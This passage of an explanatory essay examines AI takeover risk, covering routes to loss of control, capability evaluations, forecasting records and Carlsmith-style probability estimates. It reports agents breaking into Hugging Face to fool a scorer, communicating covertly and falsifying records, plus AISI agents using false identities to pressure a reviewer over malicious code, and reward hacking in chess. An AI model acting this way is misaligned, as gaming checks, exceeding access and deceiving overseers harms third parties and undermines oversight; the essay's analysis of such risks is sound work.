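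People also lose the ability to check what the systems are doing, though for different reasons in each route. The assistants give biased advice, and Agent-4 thinks in a form that even the older AI system monitoring it can't read. A plotter's systems hide their loyalty. In the gradual route, the economy and the law could become too complicated for people to follow, even if nobody hides anything.

After that, it becomes very hard to go back. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano discussed what would happen if people delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

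Because the routes share these steps, people could make several routes harder without knowing which one an AI system would take. For example, a government that kept enough trained staff to run its essential services could more easily switch off a suspicious system, whether it was plotting or just making bad decisions. But no single precaution covers every route. A perfect lie detector for AI would expose Agent-4 and the plotter's secretly loyal systems, but it would detect nothing wrong in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where every AI system could be honest.

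## How capable are current systems at the tasks this would require?

Most routes to control require AI systems that can persuade people, break into computers, handle money, do research and sustain long projects. By late 2026, researchers had tested each of these abilities to some extent, and the strongest systems beat experts in some tests. But most tests are short and have clear goals, and they rarely include anyone trying to stop the AI system.

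### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations from four experiments. In three of these, paid participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of people did:

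| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said in their old conversations, but it still led by 4.1 points.

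The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion was closely correlated with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. A system might therefore lose little persuasiveness by lying in a short chat.

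When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger and had little to lose by changing their minds. An official deciding whether to give an AI system more authority has more at stake and can ask colleagues for advice. On the other hand, the personal assistants in Ngo and colleagues' sketch would talk to the same user every day. The experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow.

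### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI with simulations such as The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version had done so in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

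A system that finishes 32 steps 60% of the time must succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time, if the steps are independent and equally hard. That is impressive, but ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because a system with a true success rate of 45% would get three successes out of ten about as often as six.

The test's main weakness is that nobody defends the simulated networks, whereas a real security team might notice an attacker and lock it out. The networks are also small, and the AI system starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The test therefore shows that AI systems can plan and carry out a long attack, but not how often they would succeed against active defenders. AI agents did carry out several real hacks in 2026, so at least some of this ability works outside simulations.

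As Fearon points out, defenders can use the same abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. If they are right about GPT-5.5, more than one developer has this ability.

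### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of task an AI system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the system should succeed half the time. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating the system's success rate to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the system can do, and a system with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do such a task.

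Reading the same curve at 80% gives a much shorter horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

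The 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon barely changed. The confidence intervals are too wide to conclude much from one comparison, but the 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to leave an AI system unsupervised.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to half, METR needs enough tasks the system cannot do. Once a system can do almost everything in the collection, its horizon depends on a few very long tasks, and one or two results can move it by many hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the collection as nearly saturated.

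Even a reliable horizon would overstate how well AI systems do ordinary jobs. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and compares the AI with people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Real work often depends on other people and has no clear standard for success. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

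METR tried to correct for this in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them. Progress was still exponential in some areas, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

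### Raising and managing money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could raise money. After a chat, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence. Talking to a professional canvasser increased it by 7 pence, although the canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 to share, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Giving away part of a small bonus is also very different from making an investment or approving a company's payments.

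Running a business takes other skills, such as setting prices and refusing bad deals. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Staff talked it into giving discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money. That model is now far behind the best ones, so the result is poor evidence about what systems could do in late 2026. But it shows that customers can talk a system into bad deals even when it handles routine work, such as finding suppliers, quite well.

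### AI research

In the sudden-takeover route, AI systems get the other abilities they need by improving AI. The companies' own figures suggest that AI already helps their researchers a great deal. Anthropic reported that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Neither figure measures research directly. More code isn't necessarily better, and the 81-page document OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks doesn't mention its help in training the smaller model.

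METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

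Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae says METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI made half of a company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

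Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it could help other developers work faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to mark, so it may overstate the improvement.

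AI agents did much worse at open-ended research in one test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further computing power for experiments. The agents read the literature, fixed broken equipment and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers who had written the original papers gave the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

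The agents failed mainly through poor judgment. They started with sensible ideas but dropped them after tests that were too small to be conclusive. One planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after five. Both left more than half of their credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of trying a better approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems.

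Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. But the agents' own review system never accepted the papers either, so the graders' preferences can't fully explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much progress in AI depends on this kind of research. If most of it comes from improving scores on well-defined tasks, poor judgment will slow AI development less than their result suggests.

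AI progress can speed up for a while without being able to keep speeding up by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, calls acceleration *self-sustaining* when better AI is enough to make progress faster, even if developers add no more staff or computing power. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that for acceleration to be self-sustaining, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9%.

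A ten-point rise would have to make research about four times as productive (1.15^10), but a gain of 9% per point would make it only 2.4 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation rough. It relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the gain per point has been rising. METR's later finding that Anthropic had sped up is some evidence that AI's effect on research has grown, but it doesn't show that the acceleration could continue without more staff and computing power.

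In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Using these skills together

A system could do well in all of these tests and still be unable to take control of anything. It would also have to choose which skill to use, notice when a plan was failing and keep people from discovering the plan, perhaps for months, and none of the tests measures these abilities. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had trouble keeping to a plan for six days, even though nobody opposed them.

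Small failure rates add up over a long project unless the system can recover from failures. Suppose a plan has 50 stages and a system has an 80% chance of completing each one. If any failure ends the plan, its chance of success is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. If the system can notice failures and try each stage up to three times, its chance of completing a stage rises to 99.2%, and its chance of completing the plan to about 67%. Recovering from mistakes therefore matters far more than a slightly better success rate.

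Opponents make it harder to recover from failure. A hacker can keep trying against an undefended network, but a failed attempt against a real company may alert its staff, who can then repair the flaw. Retrying also helps only if the system sometimes succeeds at the task. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

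Many copies, as in Karnofsky's argument, could make up for some of this by attempting many plans at once. That works best if failures go unnoticed, because discovering one plot could lead people to look for others. Even after a successful plot, the systems would still depend on people to maintain their hardware.

These weaknesses are much less reassuring about gradual loss of control, which doesn't require any AI system to carry out a secret plan. Firms and governments could hand over work one task at a time while checking and correcting the results themselves. Whether they do depends less on these weaknesses than on whether AI with some human help is cheaper than people alone.

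### What failure today says about later systems

AI systems have often gone from failing a test to passing it within about a year. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. Kirgis and colleagues' result applies to the particular models they tested, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer ones.

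Newsroom America reports that the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling every four months. Two more years at that rate would lengthen an 80% horizon of 70 minutes to about 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one doubling every four months, a 2.3-fold error would change the date at which AI reached a given horizon by only about five months.

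The trend may not continue, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier progress may therefore have looked faster than it was.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is much slower than progress on tests, using data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The record covers only four months at one company, but this kind of evidence is more relevant to gaining power than results on programming puzzles.

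METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

How long a weakness lasts depends on its cause. No amount of training would let an AI system forecast the weather months ahead, but training might well improve its judgment about research. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later criticised. Developers could perhaps use such reviews to train AI systems to do better research. That would work only if the AI reviewers can also recognise good research, which the experiment couldn't test because both papers were bad.

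## How well have people foreseen what AI systems do?

Nobody can yet test Ngo and colleagues' claim that an AGI would pursue power in unpredictable ways, because no AGI exists. But people have been giving AI systems goals for decades, and there is a record of how often those systems surprised their builders.

### Surprises in games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Everyone knew it was trying to win. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, that stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

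Moves with odds like these can be common. Suppose that on every turn there are 200 moves, each of which a human would play one time in 10,000. A human would then play one of them on 2% of turns, and at least once in about 87% of games in which he makes 100 moves. Move 37 stood out because it was good as well as unlikely. Lee, who lost the match 4–1, won the fourth game with a move to which Google gave the same odds, so the weaker player could also surprise people with a brilliant move.

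The result was also a surprise, even to Google. AlphaGo had played only one earlier match against a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, and according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, its victory over Lee came a decade before experts thought possible. People could be sure that Deep Blue would beat an amateur because they had seen it play, but AlphaGo's record was too short for them to predict either its moves or the score.

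In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the agents were far less intelligent than the people they surprised. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put simulated hiders and seekers in a space with boxes and ramps. Hiders scored points while they stayed out of sight, seekers scored points for seeing them, and nobody earned anything for touching the objects. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the agents went through six phases:

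1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders locked the ramps in place before the seekers could reach them.
5. The seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked the boxes as well.

OpenAI said it hadn't known that its simulation allowed some of these strategies. Agents could ride a box because the programmers had let them push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. The agents discovered how to do this by trying an enormous number of actions and repeating the ones that worked. A system can therefore surprise its builders through a long search, without understanding more than they do.

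AlphaGo and the hide-and-seek agents could only act inside their games. In 2025, Bondarenko and co-authors tested language models trained to reason step by step. They told the models to beat a chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some of the models interfered with the game instead of trying to win by playing chess. A forecaster who gave a probability to each legal chess move would have left out this interference.

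Ngo and colleagues cite this study as evidence of *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. They also describe a system trained to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if the claw had grasped the ball. Anyone who knew of such cases could have guessed that a model might cheat at chess, though perhaps not how it would do so.

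### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from each other.

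Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

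The attack developed as follows:

1. Many agents had tasks they couldn't solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198.
2. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.
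3. Some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They shared this with the others, and hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer.
4. They broke into Hugging Face in search of information about how the scorer worked.
5. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

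Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to want to understand the scorer more than to steal answers. But Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and in August OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary driver. If people disagree about an agent's immediate aim weeks after the event, they would probably have trouble predicting it.

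The conclusion about motive is provisional. The investigators had about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought, many far too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

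Cotra had spent years forecasting AI, and Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies draws on her estimates. Her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had got wrong when the investigation began. She had expected a few agents, but there were 1,200, and she hadn't realised how much they communicated. She had thought they wanted the answers. She hadn't expected them to try so hard to falsify their records, or to risk their own tasks to help other agents.

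People reasoning from instrumental convergence would have expected some of this, such as the search for passwords, access and information. They would have had less reason to expect an agent to sacrifice its own score for agents with different tasks, as several did. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together. If so, someone who knew how OpenAI had trained these agents could have made a better forecast than someone who reasoned about intelligent agents in general.

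### Unforeseen or unforeseeable?

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent agents, and messages that drew other agents away from their own goals. But the same report shows that parts of this had been visible for weeks:

- **12 May:** An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
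- **13 May:** Another agent searched Hugging Face for the same file, using a login that someone had left public.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to a group of agents that were using the message board during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.
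- **5 July:** OpenAI began repairing the damaged system. The managers in charge didn't understand the significance of the message board, and hacking tests resumed two days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, if it had been running. Vinge's Principle, that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, therefore explains little of OpenAI's surprise. People at the company had much of the information it needed, but they didn't recognise what it meant or didn't pass it on.

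Calling a behavior rare can also mislead when a company runs so many agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Nobody could predict which agent would start one, but a company could plan for it to happen. One such agent was enough in July, because more than 90% of the agents using the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. A few others refused and described the attack as unethical.

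Less than two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was also surprised by what agents did in a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the test with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough guides at best, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

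In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's reviewer to approve the code, but the reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it isn't sure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. In some runs, it had also mistakenly given instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. Agents did similar things in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI said it hadn't anticipated the extent or severity of what the agents did. It admitted it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

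### Did anyone predict this kind of behaviour?

The security expert Bruce Schneier already had the name "genie behavior" for what AISI found, after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). OpenAI had published a famous example a decade earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

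In 2022, Ngo and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become harder to prevent as AI systems learned more about how people train and test them. In March 2025, after OpenAI had reported such behaviour in its o1 model, they added to their paper an example of a system hacking its own virtual environment to get hidden information it needs for a task. The example is very close to the events of 2026 and was in print more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, but it was added too late to count as a successful prediction from 2022.

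"AI systems will find ways to cheat" is also a very safe prediction. It has no date and would come true if one system cheated once, so the people who made it deserve less credit than if they had predicted how often systems would cheat or how serious the cheating would be. The prediction was still useful, because a company that took it seriously would have looked for impossible tasks in its tests and made it easy for agents to report them and stop.

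### Forecasts of the rate of progress

Measures that combine many tasks have been easier to predict than the behaviour of particular agents. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. METR's time horizons have also followed a trend, but people who extrapolated from it still made large errors.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the best model at the time had a 50% time horizon of about one hour and that horizons had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about 3.3 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a lower confidence bound of 5.3 hours. METR had noted that progress might have been faster since 2024. A doubling time of four months would have given eight hours, which is inside the confidence interval. Forecasting from a trend requires deciding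 how much of the past to include, and in this case that choice changed the forecast by more than a factor of two.

Experts who didn't simply extend a trend have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave this an 8.6% chance on average, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it 2.3%. Hassabis reports that a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

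A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² | 0.95 |
| AI experts, 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² | 0.84 |
| Someone who said 50% | (1 − 0.5)² | 0.25 |

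Both groups scored much worse than they would have by guessing 50%. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. All four questions depended on how fast AI would improve, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones. In 2026, the institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

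People have also expected progress too soon. In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did eventually beat the world champion, but it took four times as long as they predicted. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

In an August 2026 essay, Cotra predicted that within six months, the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. People will soon be able to check this prediction. She also felt that the attack on Hugging Face was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is harder to assess because there is no scale for measuring the distance. The remaining steps, such as gaining influence over governments and armies, may be much harder than the ones the agents had already taken.

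### How specific could a forecast have been?

People have usually been right about the direction of AI progress, have sometimes been roughly right about its rate, and have known for years about the type of failure behind the 2026 incidents. They have been much worse at predicting when and where a failure would happen and how the AI system would bring it about. For the attack on Hugging Face, the evidence available at the end of June 2026 depended on how specific the forecast was:

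| Possible forecast | Evidence at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some agents will cheat on tasks they can't solve | Ten years of published examples |
| Agents will find a way to communicate | OpenAI staff had seen it happen |
| Agents will use other people's Hugging Face accounts | OpenAI's records contained examples from May |
| About 700 agents will attack Hugging Face in July to learn about a check that OpenAI's scorer doesn't make | None |

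Making the last forecast would have required predicting the agents' mistake about the scorer. If the agents had known how OpenAI's scorer worked, they could have submitted their flags within hours and would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face to learn about it. Better-informed agents would have been easier to predict in this case. The attack surprised people partly because of this mistake, whereas Move 37 surprised them because AlphaGo had found something they had missed.

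## Does the case for catastrophic risk need a specified route?

Suppose someone had predicted in June 2026 that about 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make. She would have been right, but nobody would have had a good reason to believe her. A detailed story about an AI takeover has the same weakness, because every added detail can turn out differently. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

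Leaving the route unspecified, however, makes the case for catastrophic risk very hard to test. If a critic shows that an AI system couldn't get a factory to make its weapons, a believer can answer that the system would find another way. This may be correct, but the believer could give the same answer to any objection, and it would sound just as convincing if there were no other way.

People can avoid much of this dilemma by asking what every route would require and looking for evidence about those requirements. An insurer similarly prices a policy by a house's locks and neighbourhood without predicting which window a burglar will choose. But the insurer also has records of thousands of burglaries, which have no equivalent for AI takeovers.

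### Ten routes and one bottleneck

Having many possible routes makes success more likely, but how much more depends on how the routes are related. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 5% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one works is about 40%.

Now suppose that every route requires people to have lost the ability to check what AI systems are doing, and that this has a 20% chance of happening. The chance of a takeover then can't exceed 20%, however many routes there are. If each of the ten routes still has a 5% chance overall, it must have a 25% chance once people can no longer check. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%, so the overall chance of a takeover is 94% of 20%, or about 19%.

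| How the ten routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| No two could work in the same circumstances | 50% |
| They are independent | 40% |
| They share one condition with a 20% chance | 19% |
| They all work or all fail together | 5% |

The same ten routes can therefore support an estimate of 5% or 50%. Listing more routes doesn't settle the matter either. Twenty independent routes at 5% each would give a combined probability of 64%, but showing that each route has a probability of 5% rather than 0.05% is much harder than listing it.

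Real routes would probably share several conditions. An AI system would have to seek power, have enough access to get it, and keep people from stopping it in time. One failed attempt could also alert people and so ruin the others. These are reasons to think that the figure for independent routes is too high. But a list contains only the routes that people have thought of, and past surprises from AI suggest that it would be incomplete.

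### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the danger without choosing a route. He considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

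| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
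| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is about gaining control. He discusses what could help a system do so, including money, computing power, hired workers and automated factories, but only as illustrations, and he expects any real case to involve things people are badly placed to anticipate. His 40% estimate therefore covers every route, known or unknown. He chose it because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone, but a world that had already let things get that bad might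 well fail to recover.

The table also shows how much the missing route matters to his estimate. If AI systems were certain to gain control once the first four premises were true, the total would rise from 5% to about 13%. If they had a 10% chance, the total would fall to about 1.3%. Proving that a takeover was feasible would therefore leave most of Carlsmith's doubt in place, because most of it is about whether people will build and deploy dangerous systems at all.

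### Does splitting a claim into stages make it look unlikely?

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a conclusion seem less likely than it is, an error Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People rarely feel comfortable giving a premise more than about 80%, so the more premises there are, the lower the product. Six premises at 80% each give 26%. If someone splits each premise in two and gives every part 80%, the result is 7%, although the claim hasn't changed.

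A second source of error is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about a world where safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Harmful power-seeking is more likely in that world than in one we know nothing about. Someone who forgets this will assign too low a probability to the fourth premise and to each later one.

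Small errors in the same direction have a large effect on the total. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points would bring his total to 12%, and lowering each by ten would bring it to just under 2%. When he tried high and low values for his premises, his totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

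To check whether splitting the argument into six premises had affected his estimate, he reduced the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He acknowledges that this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. But a short argument can also mislead, because if a claim depends on six uncertain things, putting them into one sentence makes it easy to overlook some of them.

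A better reason to think 5% is too low is that a catastrophe doesn't require every premise to be true. A government might deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive, or a system without all three of Carlsmith's properties might seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The charge of bias is a good reason to distrust the precision of 5%, but not to conclude that the true figure is 50%.

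Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turned the calculation round in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper from 2025. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, and the three philosophers describe four ways in which that could happen:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming so powerful.
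- People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and switch off the systems that would destroy it.

On this account, disaster happens only if all four survival stories fail. If each story has a 50% chance of holding when the ones before it have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of disaster is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Optimists therefore have to say which story they believe and how confident they are, while pessimists don't have to describe an attack.

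As with Carlsmith's premises, though, the result depends on how many stories people count. Someone who thinks that armies, rivals and slow factories would defeat even a brilliant system could add a fifth story, and with enough stories at 20% each, the estimated risk would fall almost to zero. People who get a high estimate from one method and a low estimate from the other should suspect that much of the difference comes from the methods.

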